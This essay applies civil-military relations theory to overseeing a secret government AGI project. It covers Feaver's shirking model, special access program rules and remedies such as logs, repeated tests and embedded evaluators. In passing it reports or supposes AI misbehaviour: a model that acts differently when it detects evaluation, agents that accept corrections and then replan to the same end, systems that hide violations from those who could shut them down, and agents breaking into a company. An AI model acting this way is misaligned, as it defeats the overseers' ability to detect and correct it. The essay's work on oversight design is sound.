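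Critics quickly raised concerns about conflicts of interest. Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reported that the four would not withdraw from business dealings with the Pentagon. Palantir had a $759 million Army contract for AI development, and OpenAI announced a $200 million defense contract within days of the ceremony. In a letter quoted by MeriTalk, the Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, compared the appointments to "handing the henhouse keys over to the fox" and asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate.

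The Army replied that the executives would make no purchasing decisions and that it wanted competition among companies. It could cite few procedures at that stage. Its lawyers still had to define a conflict of interest, and each member was to work out how the Army would supervise them, according to Defense One's *'Innovation Corps' tech execs are in training, but don't have assignments yet* (2025).

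The Army gave a firmer answer by June 2026, when it commissioned three more executives. According to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), a spokesman said that members must recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests, disclose their finances confidentially and submit each task to legal review. He added that the law bars them from choosing vendors.

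These rules are compatible with the Military.com report because they restrict what an executive does in uniform, and the same person can sell to the Pentagon during the rest of the month. The rules also work better for contracts than for general advice. The Army credits the first four members with influencing its strategies for autonomous systems, and advice to use more autonomy could benefit a member's employer without naming the company.

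Strict recusal also has a drawback. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, told DefenseScoop that Sankar may not deal with any AI program in his reserve role, though he has helped with managing talent. The Army is keeping him away from the subject he knows best. In an AGI project with a single main supplier, nearly every important question would affect that company's finances, so its executives could advise on almost nothing. Commissioning them full-time and requiring them to sell their shares would handle the conflict of interest better.

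Detachment 201 has probably done little to bring civilian values into the military. Janowitz relied on ties that involve the whole officer corps and last entire careers, whereas the unit is seven executives from one industry who serve a few weeks a year. The members only advise, so private interests have not taken over command, but seven people are enough to give several companies regular access to generals. Miller defends the uniforms by saying that units respond differently to someone who wears one, but that would also make self-interested advice more persuasive. On balance, the program gives the Army useful expertise and a conflict of interest to manage, and does little for civilian control.

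### Whether employees check their employer

AI companies offer a better test of Janowitz's idea because their employees live among civilians and can object in public. In 2018, Google employees protested Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Thousands signed a petition, several resigned, and Google did not renew the contract.

The results in 2026 were weaker. In February, during the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to refuse the same two uses that Anthropic had refused (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*). Nearly 900 people eventually signed it (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon anyway. After dissent among employees, at least one senior resignation and a customer boycott,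 its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The employees had some effect, though the customers may have had as much.

Google's employees were less successful. On April 27, more than 600 of them, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked the company to refuse classified military work, according to Citizen Digital's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract*. They warned that AI systems "can centralize power", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Google signed a deal for such work at 4 p.m. that day, according to a person familiar with it cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

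Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) gives several reasons for the change since Maven. Layoffs have made employees easier to ignore, and Google has closed many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organize. Competitors had already accepted similar terms. Many employees did not know about the deal, and those who did could not have followed its results. According to Quartz (2026), the signers wrote that classified uses "may occur without our knowledge".

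A third letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had more than 1,200 signers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta in July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive was among the signers, so the letter is poor evidence that employees can restrain their managers. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 people on the launch-day list, which akrolsmir copied in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed anonymously.

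Military discipline would remove most of this check. Service members cannot quit at will, and federal law forbids them to join a union that would bargain with the military. In *Brown v. Glines* (1980), an Air Force reserve captain had collected signatures on a base, without permission, for petitions about grooming standards to members of Congress and the defense secretary. The Supreme Court ruled against him, holding that commanders may require approval before anyone circulates a petition on a base. The law does protect an individual's own letter to Congress.

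Civilian employees of a government project would keep the right to resign, but secrecy rules would limit what they could say about their reasons. In 1945, some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb petitioned from inside the secret program, but they did not change the decision to use it.

### Values that are slow to form and hard to measure

Inspectors can't check an officer's values the way they can count chips or read an access log. Surveys show only what officers are willing to say, and ambitious officers learn the expected answers. Values also take years to form, while Aschenbrenner expects an AGI project to finish its work within a few years. The government might discover that a commander was disloyal only after he had used the AGI system against it.

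A defender of Janowitz can answer part of this. A project recruits adults whose values have already formed, so it mostly has to avoid eroding them. The conditions that preserve those values are easier to measure than the values themselves. Overseers could record how many staff arrived from outside in the past two years, how long people stay at the secure site, and whether anyone who left faced retaliation. And although values form slowly, an officer who already holds them can refuse an unlawful order immediately.

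The answer is weaker against secrecy. Those figures would measure contact with civilians, and a disloyal commander may have plenty of it. Even loyal staff can object only to what they know about, and secret programs commonly use compartmentalization, which gives each person only the information their task requires. A researcher who improves a model's planning ability might never learn that someone intends to use it against a domestic opponent, so her ties to civilian society would not lead her to refuse.

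## Feaver's model: monitoring, punishment and the AI system as a second agent

In *Armed Servants* (2003), Peter Feaver treats military obedience as a strategic choice that depends on whether officers expect civilians to catch and punish misbehavior. Huntington and Janowitz relied instead on officers' professional ethic or shared values, which civilians cannot observe. Feaver's theory could suit a rushed AGI project better than theirs because a government can set up inspections and penalties in months, while norms and social ties take years to form.

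### Working and shirking

Feaver adapted principal-agent theory, which economists use to study delegation. A principal delegates a task to an agent that has its own interests and knowledge, as when an employer assigns work to an employee. In Feaver's version, civilian leaders are the principal and the armed forces are the agent.

Civilians move first in this game by choosing how closely to monitor. They can leave officers largely alone, or send inspectors, demand records and question details. Owens (2003) explains in *Civilian Rumsfeld* that close monitoring takes time, money and political effort, and that the more it takes, the less civilians are likely to do. Officers then choose whether to "work" or "shirk", weighing how far their preferences differ from the civilians', how likely civilians are to detect shirking, and how likely they are to punish it.

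Feaver himself added the likelihood of punishment to the model. Standard principal-agent models assume that a principal who catches an agent shirking will punish it, but a president who catches a popular general may not dare to.

Shirking here means any conduct that the principal would reject if fully informed. Even a general who works eighteen hours a day is shirking if the work serves a policy the president has turned down. *Agency Theory*, an assessment of Feaver's book for African democracies, describes the two kinds of goals he uses to judge the military's conduct. The functional goals are that the military does what civilians asked, in the way they asked, with full effort and reasonable competence. The relational goals concern who is in charge, so an operation can succeed on the battlefield and still involve shirking. Under these goals, civilians should make the key decisions in substance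 and not only in name, they should choose which decisions to delegate, and the military should do nothing that weakens their authority in the long run.

Advice is a particular problem because the person giving it may gain by distorting it. *Agency Theory* compares the general to a car mechanic, who knows more than the owner about what is wrong and earns more from an expensive repair. A general who dislikes a mission can exaggerate how many troops it would need. Similarly, the director of an AGI laboratory who wants more computers could exaggerate how close China is to catching up.

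### The Cold War and the 1990s

Feaver tested the model on American history, starting with a puzzle left by Huntington's theory. Huntington thought the United States could get through the Cold War safely only with objective control and a more conservative society. By many of his own indicators, civilians did not adopt objective control. They habitually intruded into military matters, and the officer corps became more political, yet the United States prevailed.

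In Owens's summary, Feaver answers that officers worked because shirking would have left them worse off. Their preferences differed widely from those of civilian leaders, but civilians could monitor them closely with fairly little effort, and officers expected punishment if they disobeyed. Much of that expectation came from President Truman's dismissal of General Douglas MacArthur in 1951. Truman was unpopular, and MacArthur was a popular hero who had openly challenged Truman's conduct of the Korean War.

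Feaver found that in the 1990s civilians still monitored the military closely, but the military shirked, mostly through foot-dragging and leaks to the press. The gap between civilian and military preferences had grown. The Goldwater-Nichols Act had made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs more powerful, and when Bill Clinton took office the chairman was General Colin Powell, who was popular and politically skilled. Clinton's awkward relationship with the military made punishment unlikely, and the president and Congress disagreed about security policy.

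*Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) also uses MacArthur and Powell as its two cases, because there was little doubt that each man had been insubordinate. Truman dismissed MacArthur, while Clinton left Powell in office even though Powell had obstructed his plan to let gay people serve openly. Better monitoring would not have helped Clinton, because Powell's opposition was already known.

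Owens ends by claiming that civilians exercised practically no oversight of the military in the Clinton years, which is hard to reconcile with the close monitoring he has just reported. He may mean that civilians watched officers without correcting them.

Feaver's evidence is suggestive, but it covers one country, and he explained the outcomes after they had happened. The theory is also flexible. In *About Face*, Swain (2014) uses it to argue that the American military is more likely to shirk under Republican presidents, although the Clinton case would suggest otherwise. Swain acknowledges that his essay offers no testable hypotheses.

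### A worked example

A single inequality captures much of the officers' side of the game. It is a simplification of Feaver's model rather than his own formula. Let *g* be what the agent gains by shirking, *q* the chance that civilians catch and punish it, and *k* the penalty. Shirking then brings *g* minus an expected loss of *q* times *k*. If working brings zero, the agent works when

*g* < *q* × *k*.

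Suppose civilians order an AGI laboratory to stop a training run, but its commander wants to continue in secret. To use invented numbers, continuing is worth 2 to the commander, and dismissal and disgrace would subtract 10. The commander will obey only if the chance of being caught and punished is above 20%.

| Oversight | *q* | *q* × *k* | *g* | Commander's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light monitoring | 0.10 | 1.0 | 2 | Shirks |
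| Close monitoring | 0.40 | 4.0 | 2 | Works |
| Close monitoring of a secret, complex project | 0.15 | 1.5 | 2 | Shirks |

In the last row, secrecy rules keep some inspectors out, and the others struggle to understand what they see. Suppose close monitoring costs the civilians 1 and obedience is worth 5 to them. In the second row they spend 1 to gain 5, but in the last row they spend 1 and the commander disobeys anyway, so most of the money is wasted. The civilians may also be less alert than they would be with no inspectors, because they believe someone is checking.

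To include Feaver's point about punishment, *q* can be split into the probability that a violation is detected and the probability that a detected violation is punished. If inspectors detect half of all violations and the president punishes 80 percent of those, *q* is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. If a politically weak president would punish only 30 percent, *q* falls to 0.15, and the commander shirks, as in the last row of the table. Clinton was in roughly this position. To deter the commander under such a president, inspectors would have to detect more than two-thirds of violations.

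Civilians could instead raise the penalty, *k*. At *q* = 0.15, a *k* above about 13.3 would deter the commander. But a very harsh penalty is harder to impose on someone the project cannot easily replace, so raising *k* may lower *q*.

Closer monitoring can also backfire. Cowen and Glazer (1996), in *More monitoring can induce less effort*, show that if an agent's pay drops sharply once observed shirking passes a certain level, the agent may shirk more when the principal has better information. This could happen, for example, because exact measurement removes the need for the safety margin an agent leaves when measurement is rough. If civilians announced that they would suspend a laboratory after five unauthorized experiments in a year, and counted them perfectly, the laboratory could run four without being suspended.

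Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, expect another reaction. As new technology lets civilians see more and officers feel their autonomy disappearing, tacit bargaining over how many resources the president will commit to a crisis should become more common. A laboratory commander who could no longer hide anything might bargain in the same way, by tacitly making full cooperation conditional on getting more computers.

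### What shirking would look like in an AGI project

Kohn has listed ways officers get around civilians without breaking any law. The passage quoted in *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners* (Blankshain, 2020) includes framing the alternatives, tailoring advice, predicting nasty consequences, leaking, appealing to friends in Congress, and carrying out a decision in a way that defeats its purpose. Most of these tactics would be easier in a laboratory whose work few outsiders understand.

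Selective reporting of test results would probably be the most common form of shirking. A laboratory might run forty safety tests and send the defense secretary only the thirty-five that went well, and every number in the report would be correct. The omission matters even if the model is safe, because the secretary would be approving its use in name only.

Slow compliance is harder to prove. If civilians order the staff to remove a model's ability to write cyberweapons, the staff can say the work needs another month, then another, while the model stays in service. Some of these delays would be honest, but an overseer who has never trained a model can't easily tell which ones, just as a president in 1995 could not always tell whether a deployment really needed more troops.

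The laboratory could also withhold a capability from civilians. Suppose the staff discover that a model can find flaws in the software that runs power grids, and tell only the commander, who keeps it secret for fear that civilians would restrict it. Nobody has disobeyed an order, because no civilian knew enough to give one. Feaver's definition still covers this case because it includes conduct that civilians would have rejected if they had known about it.

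Finally, the agency in charge could steer the work toward the uses it prefers. A president might want the project to split its effort between cyber defense and medical research, while the command running it, which conducts cyberattacks, assigns the project's best researchers to offense. This can happen without bad faith, since people tend to think their own agency's mission is the urgent one.

Congress often learns about such things from complaints. Citizens and companies complain when an agency treats them badly, and Congress then investigates. Relying on complaints takes fewer resources than inspection, and Swain describes research that compares Congress to a fire station, which waits for an alarm instead of patrolling the streets. Few outsiders would know enough about a secret AGI project to complain, so its overseers would have to inspect it themselves.

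### The AI system as a second agent

In a democracy, voters delegate authority to a government, which delegates the use of force to the military. An AI system that acts for the military adds a third stage of delegation. The project would be the state's agent, and the AI would be the project's agent.

Ordinary military work is already reaching that stage. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that the US military used AI to help plan operations in the war on Iran, in which it struck more than 13,000 targets. According to the article, militaries will probably adopt AI agents, systems that take actions themselves, over the next few years.

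Scholars have added a second agent to the model before. Pimenta (2023), in *How do We Watch the Watchers?*, treats the military and the civilian staff of a defense ministry as two agents of one government, and finds that in Brazil the military dominates the ministry, which may bias policy. Those agents work side by side, so each can report on the other. An AI system, by contrast, would work under the project, and the government would learn about its behavior largely through the project.

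Information is lost at each step of such a chain. If the laboratory notices 60 percent of its AI system's serious violations and reports half of those, the government learns of 30 percent of them. Better detection inside the laboratory helps the government only if the laboratory also reports what it finds. Making the AI more obedient does not solve the first delegation problem, because a system that perfectly obeyed a disloyal commander would make that commander more dangerous.

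The two layers also weaken punishment. A commander who secretly told a system to ignore a civilian limit could blame the system. *Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem*, a post from the Lieber Institute, West Point's center for the law of war, warns that it would be formidably hard, morally, legally and technically, to identify what caused a neural network's harmful output and who should answer for it. If investigators can't tell a commander's order from a malfunction, civilians will punish fewer violations, and *q* will fall for the humans too.

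Theo Lipsky, an Army officer who teaches social sciences at West Point, describes a "double alignment" dilemma in a War on the Rocks article, which Lebanon24 summarizes in Arabic. He says the country must keep its military aligned with the state and AI systems aligned with human goals and values. He calls AI the greatest challenge to American civil-military relations since the atomic bomb.

Lipsky compares AI systems to armies because both can do great harm to society and both need some autonomy to do their jobs. Both are also complex and hard to monitor, so overseers rely heavily on how they perform in training. Unlike an army, an AI system cannot bear moral or legal responsibility, so he would leave decisions that require human judgment about force to officers. He adds that a human in the chain of decision provides little control unless that person understands the system well enough to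 notice its mistakes.

He also compares the US Constitution with what Anthropic calls Claude's constitution, a document that guides its models' behavior. In his view, Anthropic's document is mostly about values and lacks the strict rules and division of powers in the American one. In Feaver's terms, an agent needs to know who its principal is. If the laboratory director, the defense secretary and the president give a system conflicting instructions, it will not know from good values alone who is legally in charge.

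Lipsky offers the Pentagon two options. It could add operating instructions to existing models that reflect the Constitution, the law and military policy. More ambitiously, military experts and AI companies could write a framework of behavior together and use it to train models for the armed forces. He prefers the second option because the rules would shape the system from the start.

The second option would probably shape behavior more deeply, but in Feaver's terms, the military would be helping to write the rules for its own agent and could write them to favor military autonomy. Civilian leaders would have to approve the framework and check that the laboratory trained the model on the approved version. Lipsky proposes an outside body to set limits and monitor development, either a select committee of Congress or a joint government commission. He would give it a fixed term so that it doesn't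 become an institution with interests of its own. He also recognizes that civilian officials might misuse military AI, which a body drawn only from the executive branch would be badly placed to stop.

### Career penalties, logs and repeated tests

Whether Feaver's model applies to an AI system depends on what the system has at stake. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) argue that the standard assumptions of principal-agent theory also hold for AI used in public administration. The system's actions affect the principal, who can't fully observe them. In their view, the system has no intentions, but biased data or badly defined objectives can make its outputs diverge from what the principal wants. They call this divergence technical rather than motivational.

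That distinction matters for punishment because an officer fears dismissal, prison and disgrace, while an AI system has no rank, pension or reputation among peers to lose. If *k* is zero, so is *q* × *k*, and no amount of monitoring will deter the system.

Shutdown or retraining can stop an AI system's bad behavior, but they deter it only if the system acts as though it had something to lose. Such a system would also have a reason to hide its violations from the people able to shut it down. Wuttke and colleagues also point out that a government that has replaced its human experts with AI can't easily take the work back. The threat of shutdown is weak if nobody else can do the system's work.

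Civilians therefore have to rely more on the other parts of the model. They can try to reduce *g* by having developers train the system to be less prone to depart from its instructions. They can limit what it can do, as locks do for nuclear weapons. And they can detect violations much better than in a human agent.

Complete logs are the clearest advantage. No government could record everything a general says, hears and reads, but a laboratory can record every instruction an AI system receives and every action it takes. Those instructions include the staff's requests, so automatically sending copies of the logs to civilian inspectors would raise the chance of catching misconduct by a commander as well as by the system, provided that the commander could not edit the logs or use an unrecorded copy of the model. The logs would be so large that inspectors would probably need other AI systems to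 read them, and would then have to check those systems too.

Testers can put a model through the same crisis three thousand times, which a president can't do with a general. If a model takes an unauthorized action once in a thousand trials on average, a thousand independent trials have about a 63 percent chance of revealing it, and three thousand have about a 95 percent chance. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency notes that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already requires rigorous verification and realistic testing. He wants testers to approve a model for specific uses rather than declare it safe in general.

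These percentages assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which may be false. *Off Target* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), examines alignment problems in defense. According to a summary of the paper on the blog Intelligibberish (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized 80 percent of the time that it was being evaluated, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor, and Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when researchers suppressed that awareness. These figures are second-hand. Armies face a similar problem when a unit knows the date of an inspection and prepares for it.

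Testers can make tests look like ordinary work, just as inspectors can make their visits hard to predict. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes sending military AI agents small, harmless corrections that look exactly like routine commands. He worries that an agent will formally accept a correction and then make a new plan that leads to nearly the same behavior, which resembles slow compliance by an officer. He would therefore measure how much the behavior changes instead of relying on the agent's acknowledgment. His framework is a proposal illustrated with an invented mission, so it is not evidence that the method works in the field.

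### Objections to the model

Feaver accepts that duty matters, though many officers would object that his model insults them by treating obedience as a calculation rather than a duty. He assumes officers care about honor as well as policy and their own autonomy, and honor can keep them from shirking when everything else favors it. In the worked example, a commander who would feel disobedience as a loss of 1.5 has a *g* of only 0.5, so even light monitoring would be enough to deter shirking.

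The reply is valid but limited. A government can't see how much honor a particular commander has, so it still needs monitoring for the ones who have little. Duty also protects civilian control only if officers know what their duty requires. Feaver and Kohn (2021), in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States*, write that most generals and admirals support the principle of civilian control but have thought little about how it works. A loyal commander could spend years filtering the test results that reach a busy secretary and believe this only spares the secretary the details.

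But the reply also makes the theory harder to refute. If an officer obeys when detection is unlikely, a defender of the theory can always say he must have valued honor highly. To avoid this, a researcher would have to measure officers' preferences before seeing what they do.

Some writers think duty can require an officer to refuse. *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations (2015)* describes an argument by Donald Snider, James Dubik and James Burk that resignation may be right in a limited set of cases. Jim Golby replies that such cases might exist in theory but he can't find a plausible real one. He also argues that encouraging resignation would damage civilians' trust in military advice. Feaver thinks the republic is better served "even by foolish working than by enlightened shirking". An order to deploy an AGI system whose mistakes nobody could reverse might be the case Golby couldn't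 find. Even then, the director could be wrong about the danger, and a president who expected a resignation might stop asking for the director's opinion.

Critics also point to the harm distrust does. Risa Brooks studied the planning for Iraq after the 2003 invasion, when Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld controlled the military tightly. According to Blankshain, Brooks found that his methods made it clear who decided but cut short the dialogue between officers and civilians and narrowed the range of views that reached him. Such a loss would be serious in an AGI project, where a junior researcher may be the first to notice a problem. Besides monitoring, Feaver draws on economists who prefer to bring the agent's preferences closer to the principal's. Lindsay Cohn, whom Blankshain also cites, thinks control is strongest when monitoring and punishment work together with competent civilians, a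 culture of subordination and similar preferences.

The model also oversimplifies the principal by treating civilians as one player, when the president and Congress share authority over the American military. Owens observes that when they disagree, the military tends to side with whichever favors its own views, though it stops short of directly disobeying the president. If the president told a laboratory commander to slow down, the commander could ask friends in Congress for money to speed up.

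The theory's most serious limit when applied to AGI is that Feaver designed it for everyday control over policy, and he himself doubts its value in countries where coups are a real danger. *Agency Theory* disagrees and suggests that regional organizations in Africa could help civilians keep the military obedient. The United States has no obvious outside body that could do this.

A government can punish someone only if it is stronger than that person. Truman could dismiss MacArthur because everyone else in the Army would still obey Truman. If an AGI system let its commander defy the government, the expected penalty would fall to almost nothing, and the commander would have little reason to fear an inspector's report. Civilians would therefore have to detect and punish shirking while the system was still too weak to protect the commander.

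## Overseeing a secret program when the overseers know less

In Feaver's model, civilians choose how closely to monitor the military, but an inspector who can't follow the work or can't get into the building detects very little. Overseers of a classified AGI program could lack technical understanding, access to information, or time, and fixing one of these problems does little to fix the other two.

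### Understanding, access and time

Civilians can see everything and still not understand it all. A senator could read the laboratory's complete test results without knowing whether the tests were hard enough. Experts share part of this problem. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral student who studies AI evaluation, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that evaluations get less accurate as systems become more complex.

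Restricted access keeps out people who would understand the program. An AI researcher on a committee's staff might find a flaw in a test within an afternoon, but only if she has permission to see the test.

Even with complete records and good advisers, the defense secretary could have only half an hour for the decision. Training runs continue day and night, and the project's AI systems might do months of research between quarterly reviews.

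Each gap helps program managers control which options civilians see, as Admiral Mullen did when he kept the smaller Afghan plan inside the Pentagon. A director who wants a large training run could let the secretary choose only between cancelling it, starting it immediately or waiting a year, without mentioning a smaller run with a two-week pause in the middle.

AI could do some of this framing. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that military AI systems filter information and so shape which options commanders see. If the laboratory's model drafted the secretary's options, even the director might not know what the model had left out.

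### Special access programs

The Pentagon would probably protect an AGI project as a special access program, which has stricter security than is usual for information at the same classification level. A top secret clearance is not enough to get in. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) requires someone already inside the program to nominate each new person and vouch for that person's need to know.

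These programs have three levels of secrecy. The Pentagon admits that an "acknowledged" program exists but hides its details, while it does not admit that an "unacknowledged" program exists at all. A "waived" program is an unacknowledged one that the defense secretary has exempted from the normal reports to Congress.

Section 119 of *Title 10—Armed Forces*, part of the U.S. Code, bars the Defense Department from starting a special access program until 30 days after it notifies the defense committees. These are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers and two appropriations subcommittees. The section also calls for annual reports on each program's milestones and costs, but that requirement ended on December 31, 2021, according to a note in the Code. Under the Pentagon's 2024 instruction, officials must still report to Congress as the law requires.

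The secretary may leave information out of a report, case by case, if including it would harm national security. The secretary must then give the information and the reasons for omitting it to the chairman and the senior minority member of each defense committee. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) says eight members may learn of a waived program. The number could be somewhat higher if the subcommittees have leaders of their own, and the 2024 instruction adds the committees' staff directors and one security manager per committee. More than 500 members of Congress would still vote on the project's budget without knowing that the project existed.

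The secretary may waive requirements for what the reports contain, but nothing in section 119 extends that power to the 30-day wait. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear warheads, has a looser rule. Its administrator may also waive the wait under *Title 50—War and National Defense*, provided that the committees' leaders receive the information and the reasons. An AGI project at that agency could therefore begin work sooner than one in the Pentagon.

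### Following one training run

Suppose the project is already a special access program, and its director wants to begin a three-month training run with ten times the computing power of the last one. The secrecy rules determine which information is protected and who may learn it. They don't include a procedure for approving experiments, so higher officials would hear about the run mainly if it produced secrets that needed new protection.

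In that case, the organization running the laboratory would send a request to the Department of Defense's central office for special access programs. A working group of officials would consider whether the new information fits into an existing program. If it does, the head of the office may add it with the group's agreement, and the instruction says this "does not necessarily constitute a scope change" that needs the deputy secretary's approval. If the information is "new and novel", the deputy secretary makes the decision. Under the instruction, the department must notify Congress and wait 30 days before it creates a new "umbrella", its term for a top-level group of programs. New umbrellas are expected to be rare.

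How the project describes the run could therefore determine who hears about it in advance. The project could accurately call the same system either "a larger version of the current model" or "a system that may outperform our own researchers." The first description would probably go no further than the working group, while the second might reach the deputy secretary.

Congress could dispute the Pentagon's reading of the law by arguing that the 30-day wait also applies to a new program beneath an existing umbrella. The instruction treats each program at every level as a special access program in its own right, and section 119 applies the wait to any special access program. This argument would not extend the wait to a training run inside an existing program.

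| Overseer | What they would see in an ordinary special access program | In a waived program |
|---|---|---|
| Under secretary for research and engineering | Technical reviews and the program's scope | The same |
| Deputy secretary | The proposal and any dissents, if the information is "new and novel" | The same |
| Leaders of the defense committees | Notice of changes in protected information, briefings, budget documents | The information withheld from reports, and the reasons |
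| Other members of those committees | Briefings and notices | Nothing, unless the secretary or deputy agrees |
| Committee staff | Access for one professional staff member from each party, besides the staff directors | Access for the staff directors and a security manager |
| Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor | Access for specific projects, if the Pentagon grants it | No guaranteed access |
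| The rest of Congress | Access case by case | Nothing, unless the secretary or deputy agrees |

The under secretary would see the most, because the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) has him manage and oversee all secret science and technology programs. But he would also be responsible for the project's success, which would make him one of the least independent overseers. Nobody in Congress would have a guaranteed chance to object before the run started. The department's senior committee reviews these programs once a year, so a three-month run could begin and end between two reviews.

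### Whether civilians should question experts or defer to them

Even a well-informed civilian has to decide how hard to press an expert. The political scientist Eliot Cohen took up this question in *Supreme Command* (2002), a study of Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion as war leaders. He called the proper relationship an "unequal dialogue", in which civilians and officers argue openly about the merits of each plan and then the civilians decide.

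Echevarria (2020), in *The New Unequal Dialogue*, explains that Cohen's "active control" gives civilians a right, and perhaps a duty, to overrule commanders and redirect them at any time. Cohen's reasons are that war is mainly political and that commanders have often been wrong about it despite their training. He therefore treats military advice as experienced opinion, which civilians may question even on technical matters. He contrasts this with "normal control", an arrangement close to Huntington's bargain, in which leaders set the goals and largely leave operations to the military.

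The first argument for deference is that ignoring good advice can do harm. In 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, told the Senate that stabilizing Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers. Rumsfeld and his deputy dismissed the figure as "wildly off the mark". Echevarria notes that researchers disagree about Shinseki's number, but he thinks the two civilians were egregiously wrong. Experts may also stop bringing bad news to civilians who often overrule them.

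A follower of Cohen could answer that Rumsfeld didn't hold a dialogue. Under Cohen's model, he would have asked Shinseki how he reached the number and which assumptions it depended on. A civilian can ask such questions without being able to do the calculation.

Echevarria expects AI to shift the balance toward officers. If AI analysis makes officers' predictions more accurate, civilians will keep the legal right to overrule them but will rarely dare to use it. He asks whether the military should have some veto over policy. Civilians could buy their own analysis, but he warns that this would bring a third party into the dialogue and might weaken them further. In an AGI project, civilians' independent analysis would also come from less capable systems, because the laboratory would own the best one.

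Cohen's view that civilians should exercise active control seems safer for an AGI project. Officers can learn from centuries of wars, but nobody has yet run a project like this, so there is less reason to defer to its experts. But active control takes a lot of time, so the president would need a few cleared advisers who could spend whole weeks at the laboratory and report directly to him.

### The right to be wrong about something permanent

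Cohen expects civilian questioning to improve decisions. Feaver goes further and argues that civilians have a right to be wrong, because voters gave them the authority to decide.

Democracies can usually accept this principle because they can correct mistakes. Voters can replace a president who fights a foolish war, and the next president can end it. If a president ordered the release of an AGI system that nobody could shut down, there might be no chance to correct the mistake. Without that chance, this practical argument for the principle fails, but the argument from authority still holds. An officer who blocked the order would also be making a permanent choice for millions of people who had not elected him. The United States already accepts a similar risk with nuclear weapons, since the president alone may order their use.

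The officer could also be wrong that the step is permanent, and delay might also do permanent damage if a hostile government built AGI first.

Changing how civilians decide would be better than giving officers a veto. Congress could require several elected officials to approve any step that might be irreversible, and could give the laboratory's staff a right to demand a short delay and a hearing. Civilians would still make the final decision. Something inspectors can measure, such as the computing power used in a training run, should trigger these rules. Otherwise the staff could gain influence by calling every step they disliked irreversible.

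### Three older remedies

Congress had a stronger overseer for the atomic program than it has for special access programs today. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave nuclear development to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, to oversee the commission. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Unlike other joint committees, this one could send bills to both chambers. It also had its own cleared staff, and many members served long enough to learn the subject.

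This arrangement narrowed all the gaps and sometimes worked well. In 1960 members visited NATO bases in Europe, found that American nuclear weapons there had weak protection against unauthorized use, and pressed the incoming Kennedy administration to strengthen that protection.

But the committee became an advocate for the program it oversaw. Its chairman, Brien McMahon, urged President Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, and the committee later promoted nuclear submarines and power plants. Some influential members came from states with large atomic facilities, such as New Mexico and Washington. Its staff could be zealous too. In 1953 its former executive director, William Borden, alleged that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime bomb laboratory, was probably a Soviet agent. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, after years of criticism that it had put promotion ahead of safety.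 An AGI committee with the same powers would need rotating members who don't represent the places that receive the project's money.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972, had expertise but could not stop a program or compel anyone to read its work. A board with equal numbers from both parties oversaw its staff, who wrote studies for congressional committees. The office was more independent than the Joint Committee. In 1984 it published a paper in which the physicist Ashton Carter doubted that space weapons could provide a near-perfect defense against missiles, and it refused when the Pentagon asked it to withdraw the paper. Congress ended its funding in 1995. Its studies often took a year or more, which is too slow for a project that trains a new model every few months.

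Inspectors general work inside departments and can demand records, so they have better access than most outsiders. But the defense secretary may block the Pentagon inspector general's inquiries into sensitive plans or intelligence to protect national security. Congress must be told, but the inquiry stops. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. Inspectors general also mostly look for fraud, waste and broken rules after the fact, and few have staff who could judge a training run.

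### Embedded evaluators

In autumn 2026 AI companies began trying another remedy, letting independent experts work inside their laboratories. Evaluators had usually tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught that summer's most serious incident, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An evaluator inside the company could also check whether its monitoring covers every system in use.

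Amodei pledged in September that Anthropic would bring in evaluators and give them the kind of access employees have, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On September 29, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reports.

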